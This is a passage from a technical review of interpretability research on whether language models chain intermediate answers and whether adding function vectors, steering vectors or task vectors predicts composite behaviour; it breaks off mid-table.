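A model that gets a composite right may or may not have gone through the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked this with the logit lens. The last operation in a transformer turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same operation to the residual stream after earlier layers. If "authentic" gets one of the highest scores halfway through the network and "auténtico" scores highest later, the model probably computed the antonym before translating it.

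The researchers measured this as 1 divided by the intermediate answer's rank, which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. They used the highest value from any layer.

Llama 3 (3B) showed two kinds of processing. For Spanish antonyms, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word in nearly every example. For directors' birth years, the director's name rarely showed up, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. Most examples fell clearly into one kind or the other, with 82% scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for the presence of the intermediate answer. The form of the task did not determine the kind of processing. Adding 10 and doubling has the same structure as adding 100 and doubling, but the intermediate number was readable in only one of the two tasks.

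A name that the logit lens cannot read might still be present in another form. Khandelwal and Pavlick got a broadly similar picture with a second decoding method, and they also tested the intermediate answers by activation patching. For example, they would take a run in which the model produces the German antonym of "philosophical" ("praktisch"), copy the vector from the point where "practical" is most readable, and paste it into a run on the Spanish antonym of "bogus" ("auténtico"). On average, such a patch cut the score of the original answer by 0.95 and raised the score of the Spanish word for the new antonym (here "práctico") by 0.20.

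This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer. But the patch also raised the score of "praktisch" by 0.24, so the copied vector probably carried some of the instruction to answer in German along with the word. Patches generally had less effect in examples with no readable intermediate answer, which supports the idea that the model handles those examples differently.

Going through the intermediate answer did not make the model much more accurate. Across tasks, using the intermediate answer correlated only weakly with accuracy (r² = 0.22), and the intermediate answer was often readable in examples the model got wrong.

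### Forecasting the route

The strongest predictor of the route came from the model's token vectors rather than its circuits. A model stores one vector for each token it can read and another for each token it can write. Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to estimate a single shift for each task, then measured how close it brought the input's vector to the final answer's vector on the remaining examples. The better the shift worked, the less evidence they found of an intermediate answer. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 (3B), and the other models they tested gave similar results.

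A plausible explanation is that the model has little need for a middle step if one shift brings it close to the answer. But some of the effect may arise only because directors' birth years mostly fall within a few decades. Their vectors may be so similar that one shift lands near all of them without the model using any information about a particular film.

This measurement comes close to allowing prediction in advance. It needs only the model's stored vectors and a list of correct answers, so a researcher could apply it to a new composite without tracing any circuit or running the model. The same measurement on the second step alone, such as director to birth year, also predicted the route fairly well (r² = 0.51), but on the first step alone it predicted almost nothing (r² = 0.02). The second-step result is more relevant here because it uses a part rather than the composite.

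However, the analysis of Llama 3 (3B) covers only 12 tasks, because the model solved too few examples of the other six. Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured the relationship on these tasks without using it to forecast new ones. The relationship would forecast only the model's route, not its accuracy, which was only weakly related to how well a single shift fitted the task (r² = 0.10).

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

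The best-known example of a model going through an intermediate answer is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model, in which 30 million features replace the MLP neurons, and traced which features activated which others on this prompt.

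Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name some capital city. Together, the two groups raised the probability of "Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to features that push the model to say "Austin", so the two routes that Khandelwal and Pavlick found in different tasks can both be present in a single answer.

The researchers then tested this account in the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated features taken from a similar prompt about another place, such as the state containing Oakland:

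| Features in place of "Texas" | Top answer | Probability (%) | Strength of the new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Austin | 98 | |
| California | Sacramento | 97 | 2× |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78 | 2× |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92 | 8× |
| China | Beijing | 66 | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93 | 8× |

Someone who knew that the model first finds the state and then looks up its capital would have predicted all of these answers, including Constantinople, even though the prompt asks about a state. The places that are not US states needed much stronger activation, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that these places may fit the circuit less naturally.

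As with the coloured objects in GPT-2, though, the prediction is about an intervention in a composite the researchers had already traced. We also can't tell from the swaps how much the direct path contributes, because the researchers pushed the "Texas" features below zero, which may by itself have made "Austin" less likely.

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. One group of features represented the word, another the operation (finding an opposite) and a third the language. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in the language of the original prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the original prompt.

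For these questions, researchers can take the parts from one prompt and combine them in another with predictable results. But the language features worked in parallel with the antonym features rather than using their output, so this composite was not really a chain. Researchers also had to make the synonym features six times as strong as usual.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) ran a broader test on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate answer and half with a country, and had another language model sort the active features into groups by concept. The sorting produced a group for the right state or country in 97 questions.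 In two of the other three, the features were present but the sorting missed them.

Patel and colleagues also found that switching off the intermediate group made the right answer less likely and doubling its activity made it more likely. This held whether or not the model had answered the question correctly. Gemma-2-2B therefore often represents the right state but outputs the wrong capital, so an auditor who finds "Texas" represented inside the model cannot conclude that the answer will be "Austin".

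### When the second step comes too late

The leading explanation for such failures is that the second step starts too late. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and found that the models identify John Lennon in the early layers and look up his spouse only in later ones. If the model stores the fact about Yoko Ono in a layer before that second lookup begins, it cannot use the fact.

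To test this, Biran and colleagues copied the vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model a second chance to look up the fact. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, this produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers. That is an upper limit on what the method could repair in practice, because someone who didn't already know the answer wouldn't know which pair to use.

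The explanation agrees with the earlier experiments on small transformers and invented facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in similar models, training on single facts teaches the upper layers to output an answer the model has already found, which doesn't prepare them to look up a second one. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou) traces many failures in pretrained models to the stage where the model extracts the answer after processing the relation (such as the word "spouse").

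Timing explains longer chains less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. To see what a vector represents, they pasted it into a different prompt and let the model continue. If a model takes the steps in order, the first intermediate answer should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer.

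When Llama 3 answered two-step questions, the first intermediate answer became readable before the final answer, at layer 4.6 on average compared with layer 10.1. In four-step questions the order was reversed, with the final answer readable at layer 4.2 and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. These averages include only questions that the model answered correctly.

*Layer-Order Inversion* proposes that early layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the final answer, and that later layers select among them. On this view, the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin is common in short chains but is not a general rule. A researcher who used two-step questions to predict the order of layers for a four-step question would get it wrong.

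The study's counts also give the compositionality gap for chains of different lengths:

| Model | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) | Four steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 59 | 59 |

By these figures, Llama 3 joins two known facts 59% of the time. If each further join worked equally often and independently, it would answer 35% of the three-step questions and 21% of the four-step ones. It answers 41% of each. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in more than length, but it suggests that the model does not answer the longer questions by repeating the two-step procedure.

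### Shortcuts and new facts

A model can also get a two-step question right without taking either step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model might give because her name and the country often appear together. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Without this filter, a test of composition may partly measure memory, and success on familiar combinations would then poorly predict success on unfamiliar ones.

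The surest way to rule out shortcuts is to teach the model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this by fine-tuning several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could not chain two invented facts, but they could sometimes chain an invented fact with a real one. How a model learned a fact therefore affects whether it can chain that fact with others, even when it can state the fact correctly if asked. A catalogue that listed both kinds of fact simply as "known" would lead to wrong predictions about which ones the model can chain.

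### Newer models and filler tokens

Newer models are much better at these questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a set of questions designed to make shortcuts and guessing difficult, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Two later models did considerably better, particularly when the prompt continued after the question with filler tokens, which here meant counting from 1 to 300:

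| Model | Two steps, no filler (%) | Two steps, filler (%) | Three steps, no filler (%) | Three steps, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

These are plain accuracies, so some of the failures may come from facts the models don't know. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt had to block it indirectly, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning still occurred. On four-step questions, every model performed at about chance.

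Adding separate facts was easier for the models than chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, Gemini's accuracy fell to 36% and Claude's to 7%. Naming an element from its number is presumably easy for both models, so multiplying the success rates of the two steps would have predicted a much smaller drop.

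Greenblatt also put the facts for each step into the prompt as tables. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 got every two-step and three-step question right, and over 75% of the four-step ones. This fits the timing explanation, because attention heads in many layers can look up a fact in the prompt, but a fact in the model's weights is available only in the layers that store it. Chaining lookups and chaining remembered facts therefore seem to be quite different abilities, although both have the form g(f(x)).

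Filler text, such as counting to 300, can help a model answer a two-step question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, during the filler. In one task, the models had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With the logit lens, the researchers could read the first number at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, it had usually found both numbers but failed to add them, since both were still readable but the sum was missing.

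Another experiment confirmed that the models use what they compute at the filler tokens. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activity at the filler tokens from the first question to the second. With 100 dots as filler, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th place to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases.

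Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that recovers the intermediate values from these tokens without being told what to look for. It collects the most prominent tokens and has a language model pick out the likely values. It was right 82–94% of the time. For simple tasks, an auditor with access to the model's internal activity can therefore often see which intermediate results the model has reached, even when the model writes only dots. The auditor sees these results while the model is answering, so the procedure doesn't replace a prediction made beforehand, but it could show at which step a prediction failed.

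### Writing the steps down

Written reasoning removes much of the timing problem. Once the model has written "The director is Martin Scorsese", it starts again from the first layer to compute the next token, with the name as input. It can then look up the birth year wherever that is stored, as it would if asked about Scorsese directly. The chain becomes a series of one-step tasks, so the product of their success rates should predict the chain's success rate better than it does when the steps all happen inside the network.

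Brauer and colleagues saw this difference inside DeepSeek V3 when it solved small systems of equations. When the model had to answer immediately, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the position of the answer. With 25 dots as filler, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

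Models that reason before answering have smaller compositionality gaps. On the four tasks that Khandelwal and Pavlick used to compare models, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. The difference between DeepSeek's models was smaller, with gaps of 41% and 31%. OpenAI has published too little about its two models to show how much of their difference comes from reasoning.

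If the model has written down the right intermediate answer, the remaining gaps cannot come from a fact stored in the wrong layer. But the model may not have reached that answer, because these prompts showed only inputs and outputs, leaving it to infer the rule. A model that infers the wrong rule can carry out each written step correctly and still solve the wrong problem.

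## Adding task and trait vectors inside a running model

A function vector makes a model carry out a task without worked examples in the prompt. If researchers could add the function vectors for two tasks to get a working vector for the combined task, they could produce a composite behaviour without any examples of it.

### How to make a function vector

Todd and colleagues chose the attention heads by activation patching in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. They repeated this for every head across many tasks and kept the ten heads whose replacement increased the probability of the right answer most, on average.

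They then summed these heads' average outputs for a task. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, as one would expect if the layers after the insertion point carry out the task.

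### The algebra of lists

The composites that Todd and colleagues tested all start from a list, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives "Italy", copying the last gives "France", and naming the capital of the first gives "Rome". The composite task is to name the capital of the last, "Paris". Its vector comes from the other three:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

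This makes sense if each vector is the sum of a part for choosing an item and a part for what to do with it. If F and L stand for choosing the first and last items, and C and K for copying an item and naming its capital, the right-hand side is (L + C) + (F + K) − (F + C), which equals L + K. Without the subtraction, the vector would also include the parts for choosing the first item and copying it.

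The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent on eight composites of this kind, this time over all questions:

| Task for the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector from composite prompts | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Product to company | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Present to past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
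| Singular to plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| English to French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

The summed vector did better than the composite's own function vector on seven of the eight tasks, and better than prompting with ten worked examples on three. But it almost never produced the antonym or the French translation, and it got fewer than a third of the plurals and past tenses right. The model got about 90% of these right when prompted with examples.

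The accuracy of the separate vectors would have roughly predicted the accuracy of their composites. On single words, the vectors for capital cities and capitalisation worked best (83% and 71%), and their composites did well. The prediction fails for the weaker vectors. The antonym vector worked for 48% of single words and the past-tense vector for only 20%, yet the past-tense composite was about four times as accurate as the antonym composite. The comparison is loose because the single-word figures leave out questions that the model can't answer from examples.

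Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing an item and transforming it may use complementary mechanisms, so that a vector can trigger both. This may be why some of the sums work, but it can't explain why half of the composites mostly fail, because all eight involve choosing an item and transforming it.

### Antonyms in French and German

A harder test is to add vectors for two transformations. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025). They trained each vector on ten input-output pairs to make the right answers as likely as possible when it was added at layer 4, instead of averaging the outputs of heads. They then added the antonym vector to the English-French vector and compared the sum with a vector trained on ten French antonyms.

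The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected word. The product is the naive forecast from the two separate vectors:

| Composite | First step alone | Translation alone | Product | Summed vector | Vector trained on the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 51.4 | 79.5 | 40.9 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| German antonym | 51.4 | 62.0 | 31.9 | 23.7 | 54.6 |
| French synonym | 34.9 | 79.5 | 27.7 | 64.4 | 76.8 |
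| German synonym | 34.9 | 62.0 | 21.6 | 60.1 | 78.0 |

For antonyms, the sum did somewhat worse than the product, though the difference for French is well within the reported uncertainty of ±14 points. The sum fell further short of the vector trained on the composite, which was more than twice as accurate for German antonyms. Llama 3 can therefore respond to a single vector for this composite, but adding the two known vectors doesn't produce that vector.

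For synonyms, the sum did two to three times as well as the product. Two synonyms often share a translation, so the model will often be marked correct even if the synonym vector has no effect and it only translates the word. The result is therefore probably not a sign of unusually good composition. Testing the translation vector alone on the same words would show how much of the 64.4% comes from shared translations.

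Exact matching also undercounts good answers, because a word can have several opposites. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the summed vector scored 73.1% on French antonyms and 31.2% on German ones. The sum worked far better for French even though both composites have the same form and share the antonym vector.

### What a sum leaves out

Vector addition gives the same result in either order, so a plain sum can't encode which task comes first. Take the tasks "add 1" and "double". Starting from 3, adding first gives 8 and doubling first gives 7, but both composites have the same summed vector. If a researcher adds that vector to the same prompt at the same layer, the model will favour the same answer every time, and that answer can be right for at most one of the composites.

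The sum doesn't specify the order of the tasks, so something else has to. Sometimes only one order makes sense, as when a model has to give the first letter of a country's capital. It can go from "France" to "Paris" to "P", but it can't start by taking the first letter, because "F" has no capital. The order of the layers could also decide. If a model finds antonyms in its middle layers and translates in later ones, it will find the antonym first and then translate it. The opposite order would then be hard to get, much as a fact stored in the wrong layer is hard to use. A researcher could also impose an order by inserting the vectors at different layers, but would first need to know where the model carries out each task.

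Neither set of experiments tests whether a sum of function vectors can produce a composite in which the order of the tasks matters. The capital of the last country in a list is also the last item in the list of capitals, and translating a word before finding its opposite usually gives the same answer as translating afterwards.

### Two traits at once

Order is less of a problem with traits such as brevity and warmth, because the researcher wants both throughout the answer. The usual tool is a contrastive steering vector. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, made one for conciseness by contrasting instructions to be extremely brief with instructions to be long-winded. To combine two traits, the simplest method adds both vectors to the residual stream h, each with its own strength α:

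h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

How much this pushes the model towards each trait depends on the angle between the vectors. The cosine of the angle is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic".

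Suppose, in two dimensions, that the concise vector is (1, 0) and the expert vector is (−0.45, 0.893). Both have length 1. Their sum is (0.55, 0.893), so the push towards conciseness is 0.55 instead of 1. The push towards expertise is 0.55 × (−0.45) + 0.893 × 0.893, which is also 0.55. Each vector cancels almost half of the other. In general, the push along the first vector is α₁ + α₂ cos θ when both have length 1. The strengths in the table below include any difference in the vectors' original lengths:

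| Vectors added | Strength of first | Strength of second | Push along first | Push along second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Concise, expert | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.55 |
| Concise, expert | 1 | 3 | −0.35 | 2.55 |
| Casual, empathetic | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

In the second row the expert vector dominates, and in the third the sum makes the model less concise than it would be with no intervention. The effect on conciseness reverses when the expert vector is about 2.2 times as strong. Differences of this size occur among the personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues studied, where the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14. The trait with the longest vector also varied with depth.

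Rescaling the vectors to equal length stops one from dominating the other, but they still partly cancel. Multiplying both strengths by about 1.8 would then restore the full push, but strong steering tends to make the text incoherent. The casual and empathetic vectors instead reinforce each other, so each gets almost 50% more push than intended.

We can work all of this out before running the combination, but it describes only the change at one layer, not how later layers respond to it.

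In practice, plain sums got worse quickly as Ghasemi and colleagues added traits. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 on every trait. The table shows how much the least improved trait gained in Llama-3.2-3B:

| Number of traits | Tones, plain sum | Tones, ORBIT | Personality traits, plain sum | Personality traits, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +2.45 | +2.89 | +1.20 | +2.67 |
| Two | −0.08 | +0.29 | +0.41 | +0.93 |
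| Three | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.14 | +0.24 |

The proposed method, ORBIT, rotates the model's activity towards a mixture of the wanted traits instead of adding the trait vectors to that activity. It acts only at tokens where the activity points away from one of the traits. ORBIT usually did better than the plain sum, but its gains also shrank with each added trait.

Order again affected the result when rotations towards different traits were applied one after another. Rotating towards empathy and then sycophancy left both scores about where they started. In the opposite order, empathy rose from 6.75 to 7.31 and sycophancy hardly changed.

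### One layer or several

Earlier results conflict. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues in which summing several vectors and inserting the result at a single point mostly failed. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined two instructions by inserting each vector at a different layer, but only in a small side experiment with one model.

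Kang and colleagues suspected that the failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths, so they first tuned these settings for each vector separately in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Vectors for the language of the answer worked best in early layers, and those for conciseness in middle layers. They then inserted both vectors without further tuning and concluded that plain addition can work reliably under these conditions.

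Their results for language and conciseness are weaker than this conclusion suggests. In all four models, the combination generally did worse than asking for a short answer in the target language, and its performance varied a lot between languages. One answer they present as a success, about vaccination, is short but written in ungrammatical German. Separate tuning may well help, but settings that work for each vector alone may not work for the pair.

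A larger comparison by an overlapping team is less favourable to plain addition. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, combined nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as being formal or funny, in nine models. They scored each combination from 0 to 100 on whether the answer had both properties and still addressed the question:

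| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Plain sum | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

The plain sum averaged 70.6 when the target language was English and 26.5 when it was Arabic. The researchers inserted the vectors at every layer, whereas Kang and colleagues used one chosen layer per trait, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

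Plain sums of vectors also damaged the models' general knowledge more than expected from the vectors' separate effects. In two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge tests was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector and 41.6% with two. One vector lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, so two would lower it by about 17 if their effects added. The actual drop was 29 points. These figures are averages over many vectors, so they measure the interaction only roughly.

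The gates in the table set how strongly each vector is applied at each token, based on the model's current activity. Training the gates separately gives each vector the right strength for use alone, but training them together changed those strengths considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates had the same sign 71% of the time before joint training and 39% afterwards, so they more often added one vector while subtracting the other. The directions of the vectors themselves did not change. Knowing both vectors and the right strength for each alone would therefore not have been enough to predict how strongly to apply them together.

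### Learning how to combine

Joint training needs examples of each combination, so it doesn't help if the aim is to avoid studying every pair. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) instead tried to learn a general way of combining behaviours. They first trained an artificial input token for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words, to have the same effect as a written instruction. Then they froze these tokens and trained one more to go between any two of them, like the word "and".

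They used 11 behaviours to train the "and" token and held back four: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. An unseen combination includes at least one of these four. The figures are percentages of Qwen3-8B's answers that satisfied every requirement:

| Method | Pairs of familiar behaviours | Unseen pairs | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of contrastive vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
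| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |

The learned "and" helped on unseen pairs and on triples, although its training included only pairs. It apparently learned something about combining that doesn't depend on the particular behaviours. Performance drops from familiar to unseen pairs partly because some of the unseen pairs are harder. Title case, for example, conflicts with German capitalisation rules. Written instructions show an even larger drop, although they weren't trained on particular pairs, so the drop can't be due to generalisation alone.

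The near-zero scores for summed vectors also need careful interpretation. The answers were very poor, so the vectors had probably broken the model's output, and contrastive vectors do badly on strict requirements such as exact word counts even when used alone. The scores are therefore better evidence that contrastive vectors are unsuited to this task than evidence of what happens when vectors that work are added together.

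A row of tokens has an order, unlike a sum, but the order should make no difference here. Without a joining token, swapping the two behaviours changed accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. The learned "and" token cut this to about five points for pairs, but for triples the difference between the best and worst orders was still over 20 points. The failures also differed between models. In Llama 3 8B, the tokens beat instructions on combinations with formatting requirements but did worse on those with the unseen length of 70 to 90 words.

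### Features from sparse autoencoders

Steering vectors represent traits that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of general-purpose features, each of which is a direction in the model's activity. It is a separate network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few of those directions.

Raising two features changes the activity at that layer by the sum of their directions, but their effects on behaviour may still interact. The experiments on sums described so far do not measure this interaction for sparse autoencoder features, and Gurgurov and colleagues list such features among the alternatives to their vectors that would be worth trying. The closest evidence comes from the antonym experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but each swap there changed only one group of features, so the results don't show whether the effect of changing two at once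 follows from the separate effects. (Pairs of deception features belong to the discussion of deception.)

More interpretable directions also don't necessarily give better control. Ghasemi and colleagues cite *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark on which simple linear methods could match or beat sparse autoencoders at steering a single trait.

### Forecasting which sums will work

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly at right angles to combine well. They attribute the uneven results for language and conciseness to a slight overlap between those vectors. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the overlap appears mainly in late layers, whereas they inserted the vectors in early and middle ones.

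Being nearly orthogonal can't be enough for vectors to combine well, because the vectors that Gurgurov and colleagues combined also had low cosine similarity and their plain sums still did badly. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, so this condition rules out few pairs. As with weight changes, two orthogonal changes can still interact in later layers. A strongly negative cosine similarity is a more useful warning, since it means the vectors cancel before later layers process them. Ghasemi and colleagues' main results are averages over all pairs, so they don't show whether the pairs with the most opposed vectors did worst.

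The reliability of each vector alone might also help predict whether a sum of vectors will work. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences that make up a vector pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Researchers can measure both before steering. A sum that includes an unreliable vector will probably be unreliable too, but Braun tested only single vectors, and two vectors that are reliable alone may still conflict.

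Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, offer a forecast with more theory behind it. They start from versions of a model fine-tuned for different behaviours and ask how the activity at one layer changes as the strength sₖ of each behaviour's weight change rises from zero:

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

Each steering vector vₖ is the rate of change for one behaviour, averaged over many prompts. Before averaging, the approximation error is at most a constant times the size of the second derivatives times the squared length of s. The same derivatives limit how much the vectors vary between prompts. If these derivatives are small, adding the vectors should closely reproduce the activity of a model with the combined weight changes.

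Kunda and colleagues therefore predicted that reducing the second derivatives would make the steering vectors work better. To reduce them, they modified how the weight changes combine, then tested the new method with three behaviours (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in three models. The average rate at which answers showed the wanted behaviours rose from 42.6% to 46.4%, compared with 27.4% for contrastive vectors. Most of the improvement came from one model, where the rate rose by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 and 0.2 in the other two. The averages also include cases with only one behaviour, so they don't isolate the effect on combinations.

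Every sum is a limited advance prediction, because researchers build it from the parts and expect the composite to appear. Kunda and colleagues go further by giving a reason why some sums should work better than others. But their prediction is about a change to the method, not about which pairs of behaviours will fail. None of these researchers ranked the combinations before testing them, although the angles, lengths and separate success rates needed for a first attempt were already available.

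Even a reliable prediction of this kind would be about a steered model. If adding the antonym and translation vectors produces "auténtico", the model can evidently respond to both at once, but it may use a different mechanism when a user simply asks for the Spanish antonym.

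## Adding weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs

Steering alters a model's activity while it runs, whereas adding a task vector changes the model's weights. When Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2022, they showed that adding two task vectors to the original weights can improve a model at both tasks, while subtracting one makes it forget the task. They also formed analogies. To get a vector for recognising sketches of cats, for example, one could combine three others:

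v(cat sketches) = v(cat photos) − v(dog photos) + v(dog sketches)

This has the same form as the sum that made GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, and it needs no training data for the missing task.

Engineers now routinely merge models this way. Some merged models work almost as well as the separate models and others fail badly, so it would be useful to predict which will happen.

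### Measuring the interaction

Zhu and colleagues measured how far pairs of task vectors depart from simple addition. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses. Each run trained an adapter, a compact weight change, while the original weights stayed fixed. They added two of these changes at strengths α and β, each varied from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This gives 49 models, 36 of which contain both task vectors.

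For each of the 36, they predicted the logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token) from the models on the edges of the grid:

predicted logits(α, β) = logits(α, 0) + logits(0, β) − logits(0, 0)

This applies the same additive forecast to every token in the vocabulary. Each vector's own effect is measured in a model with only that vector added, at the same strength, so if doubling a vector triples its effect, that doesn't count as an interaction.

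Here is an invented example with only two possible next tokens. The middle column gives the first token's logit minus the second's:

| Model | Difference in logits | Probability of first token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.500 |
| Code vector only | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| Safety vector only | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Both, predicted | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| Both, actual | 1.6 | 0.832 |

To compare probabilities, Zhu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The divergence is 0.0024 between the merged model's actual and predicted probabilities, and 0.064 between the merged model and the original. The interaction ratio is the first divergence divided by the second, or 3.8%. They averaged each divergence over 60 prompts and all 36 models before dividing, and repeated everything with three training runs. They also rescaled the vectors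 to equal length, since a short vector can look additive merely because it changes the model so little.

The table gives the ratio in per cent for two merges that share the same code vector:

| Prompts | Code with mathematics | Code with safety | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| General instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

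Code and safety training interact much more than code and mathematics training do on prompts about code, but not on prompts about mathematics. The compatibility of two task vectors therefore depends on the prompt. The difference on code prompts also appeared in Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from 4.9 to 9.5 points across these models.

A random weight change of the same length barely interacted with the code vectors (ratios of 0.1–0.5%). Zhu and colleagues expected two vectors from separate training runs on the same task to behave similarly, but the ratio for those vectors was 9.3% on code prompts, higher than the ratio for the code and safety vectors. Part of this may come from moving the weights twice as far in one direction. Still, similarity between tasks doesn't guarantee that their vectors will add.

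### A forecast made before the parts existed

Zhu and colleagues then made one of the few genuine advance predictions in this literature. Before training vectors for summarisation and translation, they wrote down how strongly each would interact with the four they already had. They expected high interaction with safety and instructions, middling with code and low with mathematics. They also expected summarisation with translation to come out above the low group. The ratios below are averages over six types of prompt:

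| Pair | Forecast | Measured ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, translation | High | 16.6 |
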